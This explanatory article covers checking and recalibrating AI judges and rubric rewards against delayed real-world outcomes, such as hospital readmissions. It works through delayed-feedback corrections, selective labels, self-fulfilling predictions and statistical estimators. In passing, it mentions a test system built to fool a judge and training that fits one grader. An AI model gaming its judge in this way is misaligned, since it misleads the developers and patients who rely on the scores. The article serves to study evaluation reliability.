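# Recalibrating AI judges against real-world outcomes that arrive late

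## Learned judges and outcomes that arrive late

Language models now write many things that have no answer key, such as discharge advice for patients, plans for experiments and election forecasts. Hiring enough experts to read all of it would be too expensive, so developers have a second model, called the judge, grade it. Researchers use the judge's scores to compare systems. Developers also use the scores as the reward in training, which teaches the trained model to produce more of whatever the judge scores highly.

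In many of these cases, a later event would show whether the score was right. For example, a patient returns to hospital or stays well, or another laboratory repeats an experiment and either gets the same result or doesn't. This event is the outcome, and it can come days or years after the score. Recalibrating a judge means measuring how well its old scores match the outcomes once those are known, and changing the judge, or how people interpret its scores, where the match is poor.

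In a hypothetical hospital, an assistant built on a language model writes each patient's discharge advice, which covers which medicines to take, which to stop, and what symptoms should bring them back. A judge scores the advice from 0 to 10 on the day of discharge. The outcome is readmission, meaning a new hospital stay within 30 days. Some patients go to other hospitals, whose records arrive late, so the full record isn't available until 90 days after discharge. The outcome delay, the time from the judge's score to a usable record of the outcome, is therefore 90 days rather than 30.

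### How an answer becomes a score, and a score a reward

The usual judge is a general-purpose language model prompted with criteria to apply to another model's output. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tests judges for a dental-hygiene coach, defines a judge this way. Another kind, the preference-based reward model, learns from many pairs of answers, each labeled with the answer a person preferred. Its criteria are whatever features distinguished the preferred answers from the others, sometimes length and formatting, and nobody writes them down.

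*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs, and sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the question. A holistic rubric calls for one overall verdict, while an analytic rubric calls for separate marks on, say, accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions, so the judge decides whether the discharge advice states the new dose of the blood thinner rather than how good the section on medicines is.

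Turning yes-or-no answers into a score takes only a weighted average. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not, and each w is the criterion's weight. They set the weights at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. Suppose the hospital's rubric has one of each. The advice must list every changed medicine (essential), name the warning signs (important), use plain words (optional) and avoid contradicting the patient's prescriptions (pitfall). Advice that omits the warning signs and meets the rest earns 2.2 out of 2.9, or about 7.6 on the ten-point scale.

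The score becomes a rubric reward when a training algorithm uses it. For each prompt, Gunjal and colleagues had the model in training write 16 answers, and a judge scored each one. The algorithm then compared the answers' scores and adjusted the model's weights to make the better-scoring answers more likely. In their best variant, the judge saw all the criteria and combined them into a single rating from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, a model trained this way scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than one trained on a judge's ratings without a rubric.

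Part of that gain could be a better fit to one grader, because the same model, GPT-4o-mini, served as the judge in both training and evaluation. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, is smaller, at up to 7%, but harder to attribute to such a fit. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, guard against a related circularity. For training, they reduce HealthBench's physician-written criteria to 29 reusable ones, pick those that suit the prompt, and have a judge mark each with +1 for a virtue present, −1 for a fault present and 0 otherwise. The average is the reward. For evaluation, they return to the physicians' own detailed rubrics. This still measures success by what physicians think a good answer contains, not by patient outcomes.

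### The speed limit, and the apparent way round it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that learning from consequences cannot happen at the speed of computation in applications that developers cannot easily simulate and where errors have serious effects. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates progress in AI methods from progress in applications.

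They mainly contrast AlphaZero, a program that learned board games such as chess by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. The cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology let them drive in more realistic conditions, and that driving produced better data for improving the technology. AlphaZero needed a few hours, but the cars needed more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last.

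Besides the wait for results, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so the feedback loop may have to run separately in each sector or even each organisation, and privacy rules keep them from pooling what they learn. New knowledge about people, from drug testing to economic policy, will probably require experiments on people, and the social cost of those experiments sets "hard limits". In safety-critical applications, they write, the feedback loop is "always slow". In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same work, Narayanan says that learning from the internet is over and AI now has to learn by doing. The two present this as a worldview and a median expectation, without probabilities. Self-driving is only one case, though a well-chosen one.

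The essay also describes a tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the hospital software maker Epic, that seemed highly accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics to treat the sepsis, which is information that nobody has when a prediction would help.

A judge seems to avoid the limit because it can score an answer as soon as the answer exists, and it can give a bad answer a low score before any patient has followed it. Gunjal and colleagues present rubric rewards as a way to extend reinforcement learning beyond fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. Their medical training set has about 20,000 prompts, so one pass with 16 answers per prompt yields about 320,000 graded answers. The invented hospital's assistant could go through many rounds of training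 in the 90 days it takes to find out how a single patient fared. The time saved is useful only if the score is a decent substitute for the outcome.

### Agreeing with experts and predicting outcomes

Developers who call a judge accurate may mean that its scores match expert labels, which are human specialists' ratings of outputs, or that its scores predict what happens afterwards. The first claim is much easier to test because specialists can rate an output without waiting for the outcome. The hospital could have three physicians rate 200 pieces of discharge advice this week and compare their ratings with the judge's by Friday. To test whether the scores predict readmission, it has to wait to see which patients are readmitted.

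A judge can agree with physicians yet fail to predict patient outcomes, or the reverse. Physicians and the judge may both favour thorough four-page advice, while patients follow a single page better. Whether the patient can afford the medicine may matter far more than the wording, in which case a judge could match the physicians perfectly and predict almost nothing. A judge that physicians find eccentric might have detected something that does keep people out of hospital.

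Medicine gives the fullest picture of which claim researchers test. In a scoping review of May 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, examined 134 studies that used a judge on a clinical or healthcare task. They summarised the three most common measures of how judges compare with human experts:

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate (share of cases with the same verdict) | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
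| Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance; 0 is chance level, 1 is perfect) | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation between scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

These figures are respectable, but they depend on how agreement is measured. One judge of discharge communication agreed with humans in 80% of cases, but its kappa was only 0.59 because one rating was so common that chance alone would have produced much of the agreement. Another judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time and the majority of the experts 51%.

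All three rows compare a judge with people who read the same text. In their review, Li, Li and colleagues recorded each study's validation metrics, results and sample size, and whether it had compared the judge with expert ratings. They describe no entry for what later happened to patients. This shows what the field counts as validation, though some of the 134 studies may still have looked at patient outcomes, and some did score judges against a recorded "ground truth" instead of a fresh opinion. Even the review's phrase "clinically meaningful endpoint" refers to rubrics that cover completeness, safety and usefulness as well as correctness, whereas an endpoint in a clinical trial would be something like death or readmission.

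Judges are also checked against experts outside medicine. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of high-stakes professional reasoning, reports a kappa of about 0.60 between its better judges and the experts, compared with 0.59 between one expert and another. It then uses the cheaper of the judges that did equally well. That is a sensible choice for grading by a rubric, because the judge is roughly as good as one more expert, but the agreement doesn't show how well experts' ratings predict outcomes.

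Agreement can also mislead when the judge and the judged model have the same gaps. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* that two models with overlapping training data tend to miss the same errors, so the judge approves mistakes it cannot recognise. Human experts should catch some of these, but 13 of the 49 studies reviewed involved no human experts, and the other 36 had a median of three. No study examined whether the judge saw, or properly used, the facts of the individual patient. A discharge summary can read well and still be dangerous because it omits a critical pending laboratory result, and a judge that sees only the summary cannot detect the omission.

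Data on how patients later fared would expose some of these faults, but hardly anyone is collecting it. Only one of the 49 studies had reached production use, and Li, Akhtar and colleagues conclude that no feedback loop exists to reveal failures that appear only in live care. Three of the studies already used judges to supply training rewards, where an undetected fault does more damage because the judged model learns it.

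### Record, audit, update, use again

Closing that gap takes a loop of four steps, starting with record-keeping. On the day of discharge, the hospital records the advice, the judge's score, the exact versions of the judge and the rubric, and what the staff knew about the patient. When the readmission record is complete, the hospital adds the outcome to that entry. Li, Li and colleagues recommend audit logs and version tracking for any judge in clinical use. They also suggest a "silent mode" trial, in which the judge scores real cases but clinicians never see the scores. A hospital that skips the record cannot rebuild it later, because the model behind the judge may have changed.

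The next step is an audit, which compares past scores with outcomes before anyone changes anything. If patients whose advice scored 9 are readmitted as often as similar patients whose advice scored 4, the score does not predict readmission, however much the physicians like it. Researchers have carried out only a few such audits, on patients and on scientific studies, with mixed results.

The hospital then recalibrates. The light form leaves the judge alone and changes how people read its scores, for instance by attaching to a score of 8 the readmission rate of past cases that scored 8. The heavier form changes the rubric's weights or retrains the judge. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) develop a version of the light form. They treat a judge's score as a cheap stand-in for a more expensive measure, and warn that an uncorrected stand-in can rank systems in reverse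 order. So they obtain the better measure for a small share of cases, fit the scores to it, and test whether the fit still holds for each new system. In a trial on 4,961 chat prompts and five systems, using the better measure on 5% of cases was enough to order pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time. The test also correctly rejected a system built to fool the judge. The better measure in that trial cost 16 times as much as a judge's score, but it did not arrive late.

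What a hospital recalibrates its judge against matters as much as how often it recalibrates. Li, Akhtar and colleagues advise recalibrating clinical judges periodically, for example every quarter, which happens to match the 90-day delay in the invented hospital. But they want to keep the judge in line with changing clinical guidelines. This is worthwhile, but guidelines are also expert opinion, and a judge could follow them faithfully for years without anyone learning whether its scores predict readmission.

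In the last step, the corrected judge grades new advice and perhaps trains the assistant, and the recording starts again. For a patient who goes home on 1 January, the 30-day window closes on 31 January, but the record is not complete until 1 April. Until then, the judge keeps scoring with whatever fault it had in January. If the hospital has been training the assistant on those scores, the April audit describes advice from an assistant that is no longer in use. Whether the loop loosens Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limit at all depends on how informative such an audit still is.

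## Matching a judge's score to a later outcome

An audit needs one row per patient, with the judge's score in one column and the outcome in another. Recording the scores requires careful bookkeeping on the day of discharge. In the invented hospital, the outcomes take 90 days to arrive, and even a complete outcome column can be misleading.

### Building the record

Each row starts with the input, which is everything the assistant and the judge were given, including the patient's chart as it stood at that hour. The hospital has to store a copy of the chart because the live version keeps changing, and a later reader couldn't tell from it whether a laboratory result had arrived before the judge scored the advice. The hospital also records the advice, the score, the mark for each criterion, and the versions of the assistant, judge and rubric. If it later runs a new judge over old advice, it adds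 a second score with its own date and leaves the first unchanged.

The hospital also needs to record what advice the patient actually received, since a nurse may have edited it, and whether anyone saw the score and acted on it. If the choice involved any chance, the row should also include the odds.

It is hard to decide when an outcome is final, because a patient who stays well generates no record. Online shops have the same problem. Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues (2018) point out in *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* that a shop's software receives a signal when a customer buys but none when a customer decides not to. Their algorithm therefore counts a case as a "no" if no purchase arrives within a set window, and ignores any later purchase. Windows can be as long as 30 days. A longer window misses fewer late purchases but keeps more cases open. Where the average delay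 is known, they suggest a window of twice the average, which guarantees that at least half of the purchases arrive in time.

Half would be far too few for a hospital. It should keep to the full 90 days and set that cut-off before anyone looks at the results, because an auditor who picks the cut-off afterwards can pick the one that makes the judge look most accurate.

Matching a judge's score to a later outcome requires a shared identifier. According to the documentation of AgentX, a product that monitors AI agents, another system reports the outcome under the original run's identifier. AgentX then compares it with the verdict recorded at the time and shows how often outcomes and verdicts agree. It also offers a queue where people label runs that raised no alarm, since bad answers that a judge passed may otherwise go unnoticed.

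Vernade and colleagues could assume that each purchase traces back to the display that prompted it, but a readmission may follow advice given on several occasions. A patient may get advice at discharge on 1 January, get more at a clinic on the 10th, and return to hospital on the 20th. The hospital needs a written rule for which advice the readmission counts against. It also has to leave the outcome blank when it can't find a patient's later records, perhaps because a name was misspelled, rather than assume the patient stayed well.

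### Outcomes that have not arrived yet

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will be readmitted within 30 days, but only 40 have been readmitted by day 10. An analyst who counts the other 960 as successes on day 10 reports a readmission rate of 4%, when the true 30-day rate is 10%.

The standard correction comes from advertising, where a customer may click today and buy up to a month later. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) pairs a model of whether a customer buys with a second model of how long the purchase takes. A missing purchase then counts as weak evidence of a "no" after an hour and strong evidence after a month. The hospital can do a simple version by hand. If its past records show that 40% of readmissions happen by day 10, it divides the 4% seen so far by 0.4 and gets 10%. Out of 1,000 patients, 40 have returned by day 10 and another 60 would be expected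 to, so each of the 960 still at home has about a 6% chance of returning, rather than zero.

Chapelle assumed that delays follow an exponential curve, in which each purchase still to come has the same chance of happening in the next hour, however much time has passed. That shape would fit the hospital badly. An exponential curve that reaches 40% on day 10 reaches only 78% on day 30, when by definition every 30-day readmission has happened. *Follow the Prophet* (2021) describes a later version by Yoshikawa and Imai that assumes no fixed shape.

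A different correction keeps the premature labels and changes how much each one counts. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, borrowed it from importance weighting, a general method for data whose mix differs from the mix of interest. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) gives the weight as

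w = P(final label | x) / P(label so far | x)

where x stands for what the analyst knows about the case. In the hospital, each early readmission gets a weight of 0.10/0.04, or 2.5, and each patient still at home gets 0.90/0.96, or about 0.94. The 40 readmissions then count as 100 and the 960 others as 900. Yasui and Fujita report that their method beat the existing one in both offline and live tests.

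The "given x" is important when checking a judge because the delay can depend on the score. Suppose the judge gave low scores to the advice given to 500 patients and high scores to the advice given to the other 500, and that 50 patients in each group will eventually be readmitted. Poor instructions about medicines might bring people back sooner, so that by day 10 the low-scored group has 30 readmissions and the high-scored group has 10. Dividing the interim rates of 6% and 2% by 0.4 gives 15% and 5%, so the judge appears to predict readmission very well, although the true rate is 10% in both groups. The hospital has to estimate the delay separately for high and low scores, which it can do only from older cases that have run their course.

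Those older cases also have to resemble the new ones. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) notes that the advertising methods often assume a stable pattern of delay, which may not hold during a sale. A new records system could change the pattern in a hospital. Advertisers accept this risk because their models become outdated if they wait. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes this trade-off. A hospital that only wants to audit its judge can often wait the 90 days, but it needs the correction if it means to act on the audit sooner.

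### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Waiting longer won't produce an outcome for advice that no patient received. If the hospital has a nurse rewrite every draft that scores below 5, the assistant's original versions of those drafts will never have outcomes. The audit can therefore show that the judge passed bad advice, but not that it rejected good advice.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* and illustrated it with bail. A court can learn whether defendants would fail to return for trial only by releasing them. The known outcomes therefore come from defendants a court thought safe enough to release, who don't represent defendants in general.

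*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made small loans. D'Amour could check the AI system's decision when it would have rejected a loan that the loan officers approved, because the borrower had either repaid or defaulted, but not when it would have approved a loan that the officers rejected, because there was no loan to repay.

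Training greatly widens the gap between the number of answers a judge scores and the number that have outcomes. If one of Gunjal and colleagues' prompts came from a real patient, at most one of the 16 scored answers could reach that patient, and the other 15 would have no outcomes. Similarly, a laboratory that runs only the plans its judge scores highest gets no outcomes for the rest. Forecasting mostly avoids this problem, since an election produces a result whichever forecast the judge scored highest.

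Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose two nurses each receive 1,000 drafts at random, and one sends 900 of them to patients while the other sends 700. An analyst removes the 200 drafts with the lowest judge scores from the lenient nurse's 900, then compares the remaining 700 with the strict nurse's 700. If fewer patients in the first group return to hospital, the judge's scores identified risky drafts better than the strict nurse did. The method can't test the judge on the 100 drafts that even the lenient nurse held back, because those drafts have no outcomes.

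*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes another approach, by De-Arteaga and colleagues, to filling in missing outcomes. If several decision-makers consistently reject a kind of case, the analyst records it as one that would have ended badly. This may be reasonable for some purposes, but it would defeat an audit of a judge, because it records expert opinion as if it were an outcome.

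Information that nurses use but don't record causes another problem. A nurse may send a mediocre draft because the patient's daughter is a pharmacist, and the patient may then do well for reasons that the data don't include. In such cases, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of possible answers. A single estimate requires assuming that the recorded facts explain which outcomes are missing and that every kind of case had a real chance of being observed. The hospital's rule violates the second assumption for every draft that scores below 5.

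### Scores that change what they predict

Even a complete set of outcomes shows only what followed the decision staff made. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) criticises predictive methods that treat decisions and outcomes as independent. This mistake is most serious when the prediction influenced the decision.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give fewer dying patients radiotherapy, because of its side effects. It decides to treat those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Fast growth means shorter survival, so patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation.

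In an invented example, 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast ones survived six months when the centre treated everyone. Under the new policy, survival stays at 60% in the slow group but falls to 20% in the fast group, which is no longer treated. The model had predicted that the fast group would do worse, and the gap between the groups has now widened, so the model appears better at telling them apart. An auditor who checked only accuracy would approve the policy even though it halved survival in the fast group.

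A useful model can also lose measured accuracy. When doctors respond to a high predicted risk with effective treatment, high-risk patients do better, so their outcomes become more like those of low-risk patients and measured accuracy falls. van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model's stated risks match the observed rates both before and after doctors start to use it, then either treatment stayed the same or it changed only where it had no effect. Their proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no fact about the patient and a past policy of treating everyone or no one, but in their simulations harmful models kept their apparent accuracy without extreme treatment effects.

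This is a problem for a hospital that recalibrates its judge. Suppose patients whose advice scored 4 have a 20% readmission rate, and the hospital tells its nurses. The nurses start phoning those patients, and the rate drops to 10%, the same as for patients with high-scoring advice. At the next audit, the score no longer predicts readmission. If the hospital then retrains the judge on these outcomes, the judge learns to treat the faults it used to penalise as harmless and stops flagging them. The nurses then stop phoning those patients, and the readmission rate rises again.

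A "silent mode" trial prevents this while it lasts by hiding the scores from clinicians. It shows whether scores predict outcomes under the care patients already receive. Whether patients would do better once staff can act on the scores is a separate question. *From algorithms to action*, by van Amsterdam and co-authors, argues that even a prospective study, with predictions made in advance and checked against new patients, doesn't answer it.

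### Good advice that ends badly

*Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) treats a medical decision as an expected utility problem, in which the best treatment is the one with the best average result for patients like this one, given what is known beforehand. A good decision can therefore lead to a bad outcome, and vice versa.

Suppose that 8% of patients with good discharge advice return to hospital and 12% of those with poor advice do. If half of all advice is poor and a patient returns, the chance that this patient had poor advice rises only from 50% to 60%. If the patient stays well, it falls to 49%. A hospital that rewrote its rubric after every distressing readmission would mostly be reacting to chance.

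Luck averages out over many patients, as long as it affects each one independently. A bad flu season raises readmissions among everyone discharged in January, and one surprising election can make thousands of forecasts look poor at once. Adding more patients from the same January, or more forecasts of the same election, doesn't average out these shared effects.

Some results that look like bad luck come from a poor choice of outcome. For example, advice that clearly names the warning signs may send a patient back to hospital early, which is recorded as a failure even though it may have saved the patient's life. Weisenthal makes the related point that a single measured outcome is usually only part of what patients care about, because they also care about things such as side effects, and to different degrees.

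### What random follow-up and randomised actions repair

The hospital can use randomisation in two ways. It can draw a random follow-up sample of patients and find out what happened to each of them, whatever the judge's score and whether or not anyone complained. It can also randomise some of its actions, such as which of two acceptable drafts a patient receives or which wards can see the scores.

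| Problem | Random follow-up sample | Randomised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome not yet known | Saves the wait for records, but not the 30 days | No help |
| Outcome happened but nobody reported it | Repairs it, if staff can reach nearly everyone drawn | No help without complete follow-up |
| Advice never sent | No help | Repairs it for drafts that had a chance of being sent |
| Score changed the care | No help | Measures the effect of showing the score |
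| Luck | Averages out with more patients | Spreads it evenly between groups, on average |

Random follow-up is the cheaper of the two methods. If the hospital picks 50 of its 1,000 patients at random and phones them on day 31, it gets an early, unbiased estimate of readmissions, including those at other hospitals, provided the patients answer. Some of those who don't answer will be in hospital at the time.

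The hospital can learn whether better-scoring drafts lead to fewer readmissions by choosing drafts at random. To learn whether having the judge helps patients, it can randomise which groups of clinicians see the score. This is a cluster-randomised trial, which *From algorithms to action* calls the ultimate test of a new treatment policy. But the paper also notes that such a trial can't directly confirm individual predictions, because clinicians still choose each patient's treatment for their own reasons.

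A bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how much random assignment can reveal. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases in which the court either released the defendant on a promise to return or demanded cash bail. The court saw a recommendation based on a risk score in a random half of the cases. Its decisions matched the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often in those cases, but they were not significantly more accurate. The data are interim, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method.

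Because the lottery made the two halves alike, the difference in error rates between decisions with and without the recommendation can be measured, even though neither error rate can be known on its own. It is less certain how the recommendation would have done alone. In 9.4% of the cases where the court did not see it, the court demanded cash bail and the recommendation was release. Nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved if released. If all of them had offended, these cases would raise the recommendation's error rate by 9.4 points relative to the court's, and if none had, they would lower it by 9.4. D'Amour shows that one half of the trial alone leaves this range of 18.8 points, and that combining both halves narrows it. The limits were still tight enough to show that the recommendation alone would have demanded cash bail needlessly far more often than the court did.

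The hospital could narrow the gap most by sometimes sending low-scoring drafts. If each such draft has a one-in-ten chance of being sent, an analyst can count each patient who receives one ten times, so the record should include those odds. But Weisenthal points out that outside a trial a clinician can't ethically prescribe a statin just to see whether it works, and no hospital should send advice that omits the new dose of a blood thinner just to see which patients come back. The hospital can randomise only among drafts that clinicians consider safe. The drafts the judge rejects most firmly will therefore have no outcomes to test its scores against, unless some were sent by accident. The hospital could compare the patients who received those drafts with others and adjust for every recorded difference, but the data alone can't show whether an unrecorded difference explains the result.

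## Measuring how well scores predict outcomes

Once the hospital has matched scores to outcomes and marked which outcomes are missing or selectively recorded, it can audit how well the judge predicts outcomes. It can test this in several ways, and a judge can pass one test and fail another. The hospital can check whether patients with better-scoring advice do better, or whether the scores, read as probabilities, match how often patients return. It can also check whether the judge ranks whole systems correctly, such as last year's assistant and this year's.

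### Ranking cases, matching rates and ranking systems

Suppose 500 patients go home with advice that scored 9 and another 500 with advice that scored 5. Within 30 days, 35 of the high-scoring group (7%) and 65 of the low-scoring group (13%) return. The judge ranks patients in the right direction, but weakly. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who stayed well has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who returned, with a tie counting as half. This judge's AUROC is 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

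Suppose staff read a 9 as a 90% chance of staying well and a 5 as a 50% chance. The real chances are 93% and 87%, so their estimate for a 9 is close but their estimate for a 5 is far too low. The AUROC doesn't measure this error. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that any conversion of scores that keeps them in strictly the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a judge can rank patients well even when the probabilities read from its scores are useless. The opposite failure is also possible. A judge that gives every patient a 90% chance of staying well matches the hospital's overall rate exactly but can't distinguish one patient from another.

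Comparing systems adds a further difficulty, because two systems can earn the same score in different ways. Suppose assistant B writes longer and more polished advice than assistant A, and the judge likes polish:

| | Returned, advice scored 5 | Returned, advice scored 9 | Share scoring 9 | Average score | Returned overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 10% | 6% | 50% | 7.0 | 8.0% |
| Assistant B | 14% | 10% | 80% | 8.2 | 10.8% |

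For each assistant, advice with higher scores is followed by fewer readmissions, but the judge gives higher scores overall to the assistant whose patients are readmitted more often. If the hospital estimates the readmission rate for each score from assistant A's patients and applies those estimates to assistant B, it predicts a readmission rate of 6.8% instead of 10.8%.

A judge that scores individual cases poorly can still rank systems well, because much of the error averages out over thousands of cases. In Landesberg and Narayan's trial of Causal Judge Evaluation, the judge's raw scores put 91% of pairs of systems in the right order, but the 95% confidence intervals calculated from those scores never contained the true value. The raw scores could therefore have helped someone choose between assistants, but not estimate an assistant's success rate.

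### Correcting a judge that only passes or fails

Many judges give only a pass or a fail, and developers report the share of outputs that passed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) corrects this share with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 plans for experiments, and a judge passes 750 as likely to produce a result that another laboratory can repeat. The laboratory has completed enough older plans to know the judge's error rates. Its sensitivity, the share of repeatable plans that it passes, is 0.9. Its specificity, the share of unrepeatable plans that it fails, is 0.6. The plans that pass are a mixture of good ones and bad ones that slipped through:

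judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which here is (0.75 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1), or 70%. To check, 700 good plans yield 630 passes and 300 bad plans yield 120, which makes 750. The raw pass rate isn't always too high. With these error rates, it overstates the truth when fewer than 80% of plans are good and understates it when more than 80% are.

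The formula removes the bias but adds uncertainty, because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The divisor is 0.5 in this example, so any error in the pass rate doubles. If a judge passes good and bad plans equally often, the divisor is zero and no correction is possible.

Suppose the laboratory estimated the error rates from 100 good and 100 bad plans. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected 70% a margin of about 11 points either way. Scoring an unlimited number of new plans would reduce the margin only to 10 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 old plans. If the laboratory instead ignored the judge and ran 200 of the new plans, chosen at random, the margin would be about 6 points.

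Lee and colleagues found the same with seven real judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. For every judge, human votes alone would have given a less variable estimate than the corrected judge with the same number of votes. Their formula implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both to help at all, and at that level it helps only if the true rate is near 50%. GPT-4.1-mini did meet the formula's condition on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

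The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and estimated its error rates from a random 10% of the votes. They then calculated corrected win rates for six chatbots, and repeated this 100 times. The true win rates came from human preferences that had been collected long before. The correction shrank the bias towards zero, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

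### Which changes the correction survives

The correction works even when the share of good cases changes. If half of the older plans were repeatable and 70% of the new ones are, the old sensitivity and specificity still apply, provided the judge treats good and bad plans as it did before. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues held the true rate at 50% among the new cases and varied it from 25% to 75% among the labelled ones. Their estimate stayed unbiased, but the alternatives they tested did not.

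The correction fails if the judge's error rates change. Suppose the newer plans are more fluent, and the judge's specificity has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4 without anyone noticing. The same 75% pass rate now corresponds to a true rate of 0.15/0.3, or 50%, but the laboratory still reports 70%. It can't detect the mistake from the pass rate alone. Lee and colleagues name length, style and type of prompt as things that could shift the error rates, and suggest estimating the rates separately for different groups, such as short and long answers. This helps only if someone has identified the groups for which the error rates differ.

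Real outcomes make the condition harder to meet, because they depend partly on luck. Suppose a hospital judge passes 90% of the advice given to 900 patients who stay well, and fails 60% of the advice given to 100 who return. Then flu puts another 100 patients back in hospital, at random from those who would have stayed well. The judge had passed the advice for 90 of them, so its specificity drops from 60% to 35%, although neither the judge nor the advice has changed. The pass rate is still 85%, so the formula with the old error rates still gives an estimate of 90% for patients who stayed well, when only 80% did. The formula can account for changes in how much of the advice is good, but not for changes in patient outcomes that have other causes.

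### Adding back the average error

Prediction-powered inference corrects a different quantity. It takes the judge's average score over all cases and adds the judge's average error on the cases whose outcomes are known:

estimate = average score on all cases + average of (outcome − score) on the labelled cases

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) treats prediction-powered inference and the sensitivity-and-specificity formula as the two main ways to correct a judge. Prediction-powered inference also works for scores that aren't pass or fail.

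Suppose the hospital has 10,000 patients, half with advice that scored 9 and half with advice that scored 5. If these scores are read as 90% and 50% chances of staying well, they average 70%. The hospital phones 500 patients at random and finds that 452 of them, or 90.4%, stayed well. By chance, 260 of the 500 had high-scoring advice, so the average score in the sample is 70.8%, which is 19.6 points too low. Adding 19.6 points to the 70% average for all 10,000 patients gives an estimate that 89.6% of them stayed well.

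Most of that estimate comes from the phone calls. The formula used the judge's scores only to lower it from 90.4% to 89.6%, because the sample contained slightly too many patients with high scores. The real gap between the two groups is only 6 points, so the formula should have lowered the estimate by about 0.1 points instead of 0.8. Over many samples, such overcorrections would make the margin of error about 15% wider than if the hospital had ignored the judge.

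If the hospital instead reads a 9 as 93% and a 5 as 87%, the judge helps only slightly. Its scores then account for about 1% of the variation in who stays well, so using them helps about as much as making five more phone calls on top of the 500.

The method also assumes that the judge's average error is the same in the labelled cases as in the rest. That is a fair assumption if the labels come from phoning a random sample of this month's patients. Such a sample would reflect the effect of the flu, which labels from last winter's patients might miss.

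### Causal Judge Evaluation, step by step

In Landesberg and Narayan's method, the judge scores every answer from every system. A small random sample of the answers also gets the better measure, which in a hospital could be the outcome. The method first uses this sample to estimate how the judge's scores correspond to the better measure, then applies the correction for average error.

The next step is to fit a curve from scores to that measure. The simplest version uses isotonic regression, which finds the curve that fits the sample best, in terms of squared error, without ever falling as the score rises. Suppose the sample has 100 patients at each of four scores:

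| Judge's score | Stayed well in the sample | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 84% |
| 6 | 90% | 89% |
| 7 | 88% | 89% |
| 9 | 94% | 94% |

Patients whose advice scored 7 did slightly worse than those whose advice scored 6. This difference is probably noise, so the method pools the two groups. The overall average stays at 89%. The curve can rise steeply in some places and stay flat in others, unlike a straight line.

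Isotonic regression can't correct for a judge that rewards length, so the recommended version first combines the judge's score and the answer's length into a single index, then fits the non-decreasing curve to that index. In the trial, this raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from about 92% to 94%, averaged over all the sample sizes and label shares tested.

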